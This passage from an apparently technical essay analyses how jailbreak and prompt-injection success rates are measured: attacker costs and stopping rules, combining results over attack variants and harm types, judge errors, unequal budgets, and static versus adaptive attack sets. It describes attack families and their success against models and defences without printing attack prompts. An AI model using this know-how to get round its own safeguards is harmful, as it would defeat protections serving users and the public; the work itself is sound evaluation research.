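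The last column follows *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks that divides average spending by the success rate to get a cost per successful jailbreak. This figure rises in the table from $0.70 to $8.47 without any change in the system, because a longer search includes more of the hard goals. A published cost per success should therefore be reported with the limit on attempts. The average also doesn't show the cost of continuing, which in the middle row reaches about $10 per expected success by the last few attempts, compared with an average of $2.34.

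The calculation assumes that the attacker wants one particular goal. An attacker who would be equally happy with any goal should switch to a new one after each failure, because a new goal has a 9.1% chance of success, compared with 7.4% for one that has already failed. With an unlimited supply of goals, this attacker pays about $0.55 per success. The one-shot rate is the right metric here because the attacker never tries the same goal twice.

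The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success and judge the odds accurately. Real attackers may give up too early out of frustration or continue too long out of overconfidence. A tester should calculate k for several values and prices to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Whether higher costs deter attackers

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. The stopping rule supports this for attackers who want a profit. Suppose each attempt also carries a 5% chance of losing an account that costs $5 to replace. The expected cost per attempt rises from $0.05 to $0.30, so the attacker stops after 9 failures instead of 76. The success rate falls from 71% to 39%, even though the model itself is no harder to jailbreak.

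Attackers with other motives may not respond in this way. Schechter and Smith model only thieves, who avoid attacks they expect to lose money on. Terrorists, they point out, benefit from causing damage even if they steal nothing, and may believe they have less to lose if caught. Budget limits such attackers, rather than expected profit. At $0.05 per attempt, one with $500 can make 10,000 attempts at one goal and, under the same distribution, succeed about 96% of the time. Raising the price to $0.30 still leaves about 1,700 attempts and a success rate of about 91%.

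A cost that deters attackers today may not deter them after prices fall. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda summarizes a model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building the exploit. If the profit is $1 per victim, an exploit that costs $5,000 pays only with more than 5,000 victims. If AI cuts the cost to $500, software with 501 users becomes worth attacking. Testers who report costs in dollars should give the date and the prices they used so others can recalculate.

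Deterrence is even weaker when attackers can reuse an exploit. Schechter and Smith calculate what an exploit is worth to a thief who can use it until someone discovers and fixes it. If the chance of discovery is the same for each use, the exploit's value is the expected profit per use divided by that chance. Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time, each success is worth $10, and each use has a 2% chance of leading the provider to block the technique. Leaving out the risk of punishment, the jailbreak is worth 0.9 × $10 / 0.02, or $450, far more than the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated it costs to find one against Grok 4.5.

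Doubling the chance of discovery halves the value to $225. The provider would have to block the technique after about six uses on average to push the value below $58. Faster detection can therefore deter attackers even when the first success remains cheap. It does less against someone who publishes the technique for free, because others can use it without paying for the search.

Attackers blocked by one system's safeguards could also look for another system that will help them, as Timm and colleagues warn. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the relevant cost is the lowest cost of breaking any of them. A provider that makes its model harder to break may mainly shift misuse to competitors' models and barely change the overall risk.

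### How much a defender should spend

A defender also has to decide how much protection is worth buying. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) assume that each additional dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the previous dollar. A company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

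In one formula from *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a less technical account of the model, spending z million dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + z. If the expected loss is $4 million, spending $1 million reduces it to $2 million, and any further dollar saves less than a dollar. The best budget is therefore $1 million, a quarter of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad classes of such formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Later researchers found other formulas for which the best budget exceeds this limit.

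The 37% rule could badly mislead an AI provider that counted only its own losses. If the expected losses from misuse are $1 million for the provider and $9 million for other people, the limit on security spending is $370,000 based on the provider's losses but $3.7 million based on everyone's. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that includes losses to others.

The model also holds the probability of an attempted attack fixed. If stronger safeguards deter some attackers, security spending is worth more than the model implies. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a decision-maker would not treat a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to its expected loss. Their calculation can help a provider set a budget for preventing spam or fraud, but it can't determine how much to spend on keeping an AI model from helping to build a biological weapon.

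## Combining results across requests, attack variants and types of harm

Testers average over more than attempts. Most attacks have settings, such as the template or the number of rounds, and each combination of settings is a variant of the attack. A test set also contains many requests and several types of harm. A published attack success rate usually combines all of these into one figure, and each way of combining them corresponds to a different attacker.

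### Mean, best and union over variants

Suppose a tester tries three variants of an attack once on each of five goals.

| Variant | Goals achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 40% |
| B | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| C | 4 | 20% |

The mean over variants is 33%, which is the success rate an attacker who picks a variant at random should expect. The best single variant achieves 40%, which fits an attacker who knows which variant works best overall, perhaps from a published paper, and uses only that one. The union, meaning the share of goals on which at least one variant works, is 80%, because goal 5 is the only one on which all three fail. This figure fits an attacker who tries every variant.

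The union assumes a larger budget than the other two figures, since trying every variant takes up to three attempts per goal. An attacker with two attempts per goal could use any two variants and achieve three goals, or 60%. The subset formula for ASR@k also gives 60% if n is the number of variants and c the number that work on a goal. A tester can therefore use it to plot the whole curve from the mean (one variant) to the union (all three).

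Choosing the best attack variant and measuring its success rate on the same goals overestimates that rate. If 36 variants each had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the highest score on 100 goals would be about 60%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of goals and measuring its success rate on another.

### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

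Papers on new attacks often publish only the best variant's rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose adding two measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) describes how far the best variant is above the average one:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

The VSM is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when the best variant is far above the mean. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one tested variant achieves. In the five-goal example, the VSM is 0.17 and the union coverage is 80%.

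Maple and colleagues applied both measures to two attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests and three open models. In the first attack, a helper model rewrites the prompt after each reply. They tested nine variants of it, combining three templates with limits of one, two and three rounds. The second attack disguises the request by encoding it, and they tested 36 combinations of its two settings. They ran each variant once per request.

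| Attack and model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The union was 18 to 33 percentage points above the best variant. A provider that saw only the 17% for Llama 3.1 8B would not know that the same attack, with other settings, worked on another 26 of the 100 requests.

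Maple and colleagues conclude that different variants work on different requests, but extra attempts could explain much of the gap between the best variant and the union of all variants. The best encoding variant had one run per request, while the union had 36. On Mistral 7B with three rounds, the three rewriting templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests separately and 88% together. Three runs of the best template might have done as well, since they would succeed on 97% if every request were equally hard. A fairer test would run the best variant as many times as there are variants and compare its ASR@k with the union's success rate.

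The VSM also depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral 7B, 15 of the 36 encoding variants never worked, and the six most successful ones shared one setting value. If the researchers had tested only those six, the best rate would still have been 81%, but the mean would have been 66% and the VSM 0.19 instead of 0.80. For the rewriting attack, the mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds, which differ from the three-round runs more in budget than in technique. Counting only the three-round variants lowers the VSM on Mistral 7B from 0.425 to 0.145.

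A mean over variants is therefore only as meaningful as the list of variants. Real attackers probably drop a setting that never works, so weighting all the tested variants equally understates what attackers can do after a little practice. The union can overstate this, because adding variants can only increase it. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to publish the list of variants and the success rate of each, which lets readers calculate the mean for whatever mix they consider realistic. To calculate the union for a smaller set of variants, readers also need to know which requests each variant succeeded on.

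### Weighting types of harm

A low overall rate can hide one type of harm on which attacks often succeed. The figures below are invented.

| Type of harm | Requests in the test | Success rate | Share of harmful requests in real use | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 60 | 5% | 70% | 1 |
| Harassment | 30 | 10% | 29% | 2 |
| Weapons | 10 | 60% | 1% | 10 |

These results support an overall rate of anything from 7% to 60%.

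| Weighting | Overall rate | Attacker or decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency in real use | 7% | Predicting how often ordinary users will get harmful answers |
| Equal weight per request | 12% | Comparing two systems on the same test |
| Equal weight per type | 25% | A first check, when nobody knows what attackers will want |
| By severity | 48% | Deciding which safeguards to improve first |
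| Worst type only | 60% | An attacker who wants exactly that, or a release rule that every type must pass |

Evaluations usually give each request equal weight, but the result then depends on how many requests of each type the testers happened to write. Similarly, giving each step equal weight makes longer tasks count more. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined a guard model that labels each step of an AI agent's work as safe or unsafe. Harmful tasks averaged 7.3 steps and benign ones 1.7. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe steps it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every task did.

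One type of harm can lower a model's average score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas when it had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from requests about illegal substances. If the areas had equal weight and that one accounted for two thirds of the difference, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 18 points lower than Opus 5 on illegal substances. But many of the failed responses discouraged drug use while giving too much practical detail, so the larger number of failures may not mean much more harm.

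Averaging over kinds of conversation can hide just as much. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of longer conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the 60% rose to 94%.

#### Frequency in real use

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so its failure rate was about twice as high for the second group. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common. The expected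 frequency was therefore about six times as high, at roughly one unrefused request in 15,000 messages, compared with one in 90,000 for self-harm. (The results for violence and sexual content don't fit the formula, apparently because the paper's table swaps their frequencies.)

This weighting suits a provider that wants to predict everyday harm. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a weapon isn't deterred by how rarely other people ask for one. In the invented example, an increase in the success rate for weapons from 60% to 100% would raise the frequency-weighted rate by only 0.4 points.

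#### Severity

Few tests grade severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

The numbers chosen for a severity scale can strongly affect the combined result. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, had GPT-4o rate the harm behind each request from 0 to 10, with minor, reversible harm at 1 to 3 and lethal or catastrophic harm at 7 to 10. Averaging these scores treats ten trivial harms rated 1 as equal to one catastrophe rated 10. In the invented example, suppose expected harm is frequency times success rate times severity. Weapons then account for 39% of the expected harm if their severity weight is 10, and 98% if it is 1,000. At the higher weight, the success rates for scams and harassment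 hardly affect the total.

Severity weights can also make little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave questions about building rules a weight of 3 if they concerned danger to life, 2 if they concerned compliance and 1 otherwise. The weights could have changed the error rate by about 17%, but they changed it by only about 4% because errors were only slightly more common on questions about danger to life. Testers don't need to debate the weights when success rates are similar across types of harm.

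#### The worst type

Reporting the worst type of harm avoids choosing weights, and it fits a specialist attacker who wants only one kind of help. It is also the noisiest figure. Six successes on ten weapons requests are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and the more types a test includes, the more likely one is to look bad by chance.

Scores for different types of harm must also be comparable before they are combined. Anthropic grades longer conversations under different rules for each risk area and warns against comparing scores across areas. An area may have the lowest score only because its rules are the strictest. A provider can still set a separate limit for each type of harm, even if the grading differs.

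### One technique for many goals

Two systems with the same ASR@k can differ in how well the best single technique works, which matters to both attackers and defenders. Suppose testers try 80 techniques once on each of 100 goals. On system X, one technique works on 80 goals and the other 79 never work. On system Y, each technique works on one goal, and no two work on the same goal. On both systems, the mean success rate is 1% and at least one technique works on 80% of the goals, so ASR@80 is 80% for an attacker who tries every technique. But the best single technique works on 80% of the goals on X and only 1% on Y.

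Once an attacker on system X has found the technique that works, each further goal takes one attempt. On system Y, the attacker has to search again for every goal, which takes about 40 attempts on average. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker with one account has only about a 25% chance of finding the right technique before being banned. A defender could protect 80 goals on system X with one good fix, but would need 80 fixes on system Y.

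The VSM is 0.99 on system X and 0 on system Y. Maple and colleagues treat a high VSM as a warning that the published rate is not typical of the attack, but here system X is the easier of the two to misuse.

The technique on system X resembles the universal jailbreaks whose price Timm and colleagues estimated. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, but it sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic thinks people will probably find such jailbreaks eventually. Breadth matters most when an attack has several steps, because a narrow technique may help with one step but not the next.

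Trajectory Labs, a contractor, tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that four had led to a working exploit, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical parts. All the successful approaches were specific to their tasks, and the testers found no universal jailbreak. A success rate per task would count those four exploits the same as four produced by a single reusable prompt.

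### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate also counts an answer as a success if the attacker could have found it in a textbook. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

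- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack. A technique that needs many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high.
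- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The total determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the risk, as on the Richter scale. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix will be available soon, but may not lower it.

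Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, lists some of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The scale's main strength is that it measures what the attacker gains. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The attack success rate would be the same in both cases. The scale also applies to a single reported jailbreak, which has no success rate because there is no test set.

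A rating can go out of date because the baseline moves. Capability gain falls as other tools improve, and discoverability jumps when someone posts the technique online. Different kinds of problem can also get the same total. A jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for breadth has the same total as one that scores 1 and 2, if the other scores match. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and it measures breadth across tasks, not across AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system from an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks, includes the number of models and vendors affected.

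A severity level describes one known jailbreak. It doesn't estimate how many others an attacker could find, so it can't replace a success rate. It also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. That system became a common language, but it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. Similarly, the same jailbreak could be harmless in a customer-service chatbot and disastrous in an agent that controls a company's servers.

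Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should maintain the scale on which others judge their models. Its author helped found a competing project, but the concern is reasonable. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak behind the export controls was minor. The capability gain axis can also set a rating to zero, and its score depends on which other tools the assessor chooses for comparison.

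## Errors that distort results over many attempts

Some mistakes that barely affect a single attempt dominate the result over a hundred, so a tester can describe the attacker correctly, choose a suitable k and still publish a wrong figure. Judging errors and unequal budgets mostly make attacks look stronger than they are, while duplicated attempts and fixed lists of attacks mostly make systems look safer.

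### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. With one attempt per goal, this adds at most one percentage point to the attack success rate. But ASR@k counts a goal as achieved if any of its k attempts gets a success verdict, so the judge has k chances to make the mistake. If f is the false-positive rate per response and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a goal the attacker never achieves is

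1 − (1 − f)^k

If each failed attempt has an independent probability f of being wrongly counted as a success, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With an f of 1%, about 63% of goals on which every attempt fails will show a false success within 100 attempts.

Good judges make more mistakes than that on difficult responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Timm and colleagues checked their own judge against 600 human-labelled jailbreak attempts and found a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

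| False-positive rate per response | False success within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.3% | 21% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.8% | 45% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom two rows probably exaggerate the problem in an ordinary test. Most attempts against a well-defended model end in plain refusals, which judges rarely misread, while these checks used many ambiguous responses. Mu's second set contained no refusals. For two of their four models, Timm and colleagues chose equal numbers of responses the judge had marked as successes and as failures, which over-represents false successes. Mistakes also tend to cluster on certain goals instead of occurring independently. Even so, a false-success rate of 0.1% would be hard to detect in a sample of 600 and could raise ASR@100 by as much as 10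 points.

Missed successes distort the results less, because the judge can still detect a later success. The judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed them at random, the measured ASR@100 for a goal with p = 0.01 would fall from 63% to 54%. But misses aren't always random. This judge missed 33% of the successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so it would make the biology safeguards look better than they are.

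A judge's errors can also bias comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge makes more false positives on one system and more misses on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. They also cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

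### One experiment, four success rates

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests and three judges. The simplest judge, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model that follows a rubric. They used this third judge in the repetition experiment described in the first section.

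Of the eight attacks, the one that translates requests into less common languages had the highest success rate under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under the rubric (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping the attacker.

The judges also gave very different success rates for that experiment, in which Llama 2 7B received each unaltered request 100 times: 50% for the rubric judge, 80% for the classifier and 100% for keyword matching. An informal check by hand, using subjective criteria, gave about 42%. That isn't a firm reference value, but it suggests that the rubric judge was much closer to the truth than the other two.

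A tester can't correct these figures by subtracting a constant, because the classifier was more lenient than the rubric judge on translated requests but much stricter on requests wrapped in a fictional story. The classifier found no successes for the story attack, while the rubric judge found them in 37.3% of cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers five attacks on four open models, with human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had scored as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because it swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) In one comparison, a best-of-n attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate based on the judge's scores, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged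 responses that were actually harmful.

That correction is rough, because a goal with several flagged responses counts as achieved if just one of them is a real success. The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, applies only to its difficult sample, which excludes every response the first judge rated safe. But that sample is relevant to best-of-n tests, where a few flagged responses decide the result and the thousands of correctly identified refusals don't affect it.

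### Finding and removing false successes

Checking a judge on individual responses is a poor way to show that it is reliable enough for large k. To keep false successes below 5% of unachievable goals at k = 100, f must be at most about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the judge to produce no false positives on about 5,840 responses that people had confirmed as failures. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the complete procedure instead, including any step that selects which responses the judge sees. For their classifier, a separate scoring model first picked one of the 100 responses, and the kinds of responses it tended to pick also affected the result.

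The most practical correction is to have people check the responses that the judge marks as successes. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. The attacker can achieve 20 of the goals, with p = 0.05 on each, and can never achieve the other 80. With f = 1%, the judge will report a false success on about 51 of those 80 goals, so the measured ASR@100 will be about 71% instead of 20%. But the judge will mark only about 200 of the 10,000 responses as successes, roughly half of them correctly. Reading those 200 would remove the error.

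The tester should start with goals that have only one or two flagged responses in 100 attempts, since these are the most doubtful. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts (f = 1%), an unachievable goal gets one false success on average, and three or more only 8% of the time. The tester should read the flagged responses rather than discard them, because a real but rare success can produce the same count.

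The test shouldn't stop at the first flagged response. If that response turns out to be harmless, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal. If each had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, ten of them would include at least one 92% of the time. If the attacker can't achieve the goal, however, all ten will be false positives, so someone still has to read them.

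Adding more automated judges does not correct errors they share. On several types of request in the same study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Asking one judge repeatedly, as Monteuuis and colleagues did, filters out random changes of verdict but leaves any mistake the judge makes every time. If an attack uses a judge's scores to choose its next attempt, a different judge should give the final verdict, because the attack may have found the first judge's weaknesses instead of the target's. Testers should also read a random sample of the responses marked as failures, since checking only the successes can't reveal successful attacks the judge missed.

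### Unequal budgets

A comparison of two attacks is unfair if one had more attempts than the other, even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model. An attack that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while one that added optimized text to each request scored 31%.

The 89% score came from 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge. The 31% score came from a single response per request, using the text from the last of 500 optimization steps. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the first attack could be far less effective per attempt and still score much higher. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer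 by taking 392 of the 500 texts from the optimization and counting a request as broken if any of them worked.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, another open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests and the story attack on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, across five separate searches, while the story attack drew only one. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% of requests and the story attack on 66%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so part of its decline may come from having fewer starting points.

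Readers can often detect unequal budgets by multiplying the number of settings, templates, rounds and samples to get each attack's total responses. In new tests, a shared limit on target calls, like the one He and colleagues used, prevents the problem. In old tests, the subset formula can convert results from independent attempts to a common k if the testers recorded the number of successes for each goal. Such records are often missing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code.

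### The resampling baseline

Papers on new attacks usually use the unaltered requests as a baseline, but may include only one attempt at each. In one study of 17 attacks on eight models, an attack counted as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, while the baseline had a single attempt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the reported success rate was 88% for the best attack and 31% for the baseline, which makes the attack look very powerful.

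Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 attempts, sending each of the same 160 requests 50 times without any attack, at a temperature of 2.0. 83% of the requests got at least one successful response. Most of the other attacks in the original study had scored below 60% on this model.

The 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable because they come from different judges. A temperature of 2.0 also produces more incoherent text, which the judge had 50 chances to mistake for a success. Some of the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues counted only one clear violation among the ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. The result therefore shows that much of the best attack's apparent advantage could come from having 50 attempts instead of one, but not that repeating a request gets dangerous help from this model 83% of the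 time.

Every claim about success within k attempts therefore needs a resampling baseline, in which each unaltered request is sent k times with the same settings and the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the one-attempt baseline next to it. Suppose unaltered requests succeed on 5% of goals with one attempt and 40% with 50, and the attack succeeds on 55% with 50. Repetition accounts for 35 points of the increase and the attack for 15. Results for each goal would also show whether the attack achieves goals that repetition never does. If it does, the 15-point difference would understate its usefulness.

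The baseline also matters to a tester who cares only about the system's safety. If simply repeating a request achieves 40% of the goals, an attacker who is willing to keep trying can achieve them without any skill. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more demanding baseline, the method of Hughes and colleagues, which randomly changes the request before each attempt.

### Attempts that aren't distinct

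Repeating an attempt gives the attacker a new chance only if something changes. If the prompt is fixed and the system is nearly deterministic, 100 attempts will produce nearly the same output 100 times. This can happen when a tester sets the temperature to 0, fixes the random seed or queries a system that reuses stored answers.

Counting copies of one result as separate attempts makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. After 100 independent failures, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 3%. After one failure it is 95%, and copying that failure 99 times doesn't lower it. Copying a success is just as misleading, because it makes the attack look perfectly reliable.

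Zhang and colleagues propose a simple check, which they devised after finding this fault in their own tests:

1. Count the distinct responses to each goal.
2. Divide each count by the number of attempts.
3. Take the median over the goals.

A value near 1 means that almost every response was different. If all 100 responses to a typical goal are the same, the value is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues got 0.97 to 1.00 in their main tests.

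A low value suggests that the test may be faulty but doesn't prove it. A filter that blocks an attack usually returns the same refusal each time, so identical responses may mean that the defence is working. The tester can check whether this is the case by recording which responses came from the filter. If the filter always classifies the same text the same way, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked prompt but gets a new chance by rewording it. A test of an attacker who rewords prompts therefore needs new wordings.

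A high value can be misleading too, because exact matching treats two responses as distinct if they differ by one word. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a model at a setting that should always pick the most likely token, and still got two slightly different answers to the same request. One said a technique could influence people's "behavior" and the other "thoughts and behaviors", and most of the remaining text was identical. A hundred such answers could pass the check without adding anything new. Testers should also read a few responses side by side.

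To correct this error, the tester has to rerun the attempts with the randomness that real users would encounter, or with a different prompt each time if the attacker would vary the prompt. If the deployed system is deterministic, the tester should count each distinct prompt as one attempt.

### Static attack sets

A static attack set can be a poor measure of how well a defence resists a persistent attacker, even if it contains a thousand different prompts. The prompts don't change in response to what the system does, and the defence's developers may have used the same ones to design or train it. An attack success rate of 0% shows that the defence stops the attacks in the set, but not that it stops someone who sees a refusal and tries something else.

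*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The defences included added instructions, special training, filters and hidden checks for tampering. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

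Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had allowed as few as 1% of the attacks in a static set, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. Against a defence that relies on a hidden check, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the check worked and 95% when the attacker did.

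Nasr and colleagues verified the successful attacks by hand, so judge error doesn't explain these results. Larger budgets may explain part of them. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and didn't try to measure how much effort it takes to defeat each defence, so the increase from 1% to 95% combines the effects of adapting and trying harder. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded every time, but the human figure is for the whole group rather than one person. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but not how often a motivated individual with a hundred attempts would.

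#### Whether static sets are still worth using

Defenders of static sets can reply that these tests are repeatable, and that two laboratories can run the same list on two systems and compare the results. The result of an adaptive test depends on the skill of whoever runs it. Nasr and colleagues concede that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure and chose a different attack for each defence.

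The reply is right about some uses. A static set can show whether an update has reopened a known weakness, and it reasonably represents people who copy published jailbreaks unchanged. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a static test can measure that kind of benefit.

Timm and colleagues use a static test in this limited way. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them on every combination of technique and request would have cost too much. They present the result as a minimum standard, which a system can meet and still be insecure. A system that fails is open to attacks that other developers already know how to stop.

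Repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, however. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a development team that adds a benchmark to a new model's training data without the evaluators' knowledge. The benchmark hasn't changed, but it can no longer show whether the new model is better than the old one. A public list of attacks has the same problem once some developers have trained on it and others haven't. Static attacks can also rank systems differently from adaptive ones, as the *BrowseSafe++* results for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 showed.

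Testers can make adaptive tests more comparable by running the same attacking program on every system, with the same budget and the same information about the defences, and repeating the whole test to measure how much chance affects the result. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against designing defences to beat such a program, because a defence tuned to one program may fail against the next. They also recommend that people who propose a defence try to break it by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

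## What published evaluations assume about the attacker

Developers publish many of their attack success rates in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. They may report a dozen such rates in one card without specifying what kind of attacker each rate applies to. Readers can usually infer this from four details: what counted as an attempt, how many attempts there were, whether the attacks adapted to the target, and which safeguards were running.

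The tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 imply at least six different attackers. The figures below don't describe the newest version, because Anthropic released a successor on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Fifteen attacks that worked elsewhere

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people wrote prompt injections against leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen.

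| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The people who wrote these attacks could adapt them, but the benchmark replays them unchanged. The last column therefore applies to an attacker who can show the same agent fifteen messages from a proven collection but doesn't revise them.

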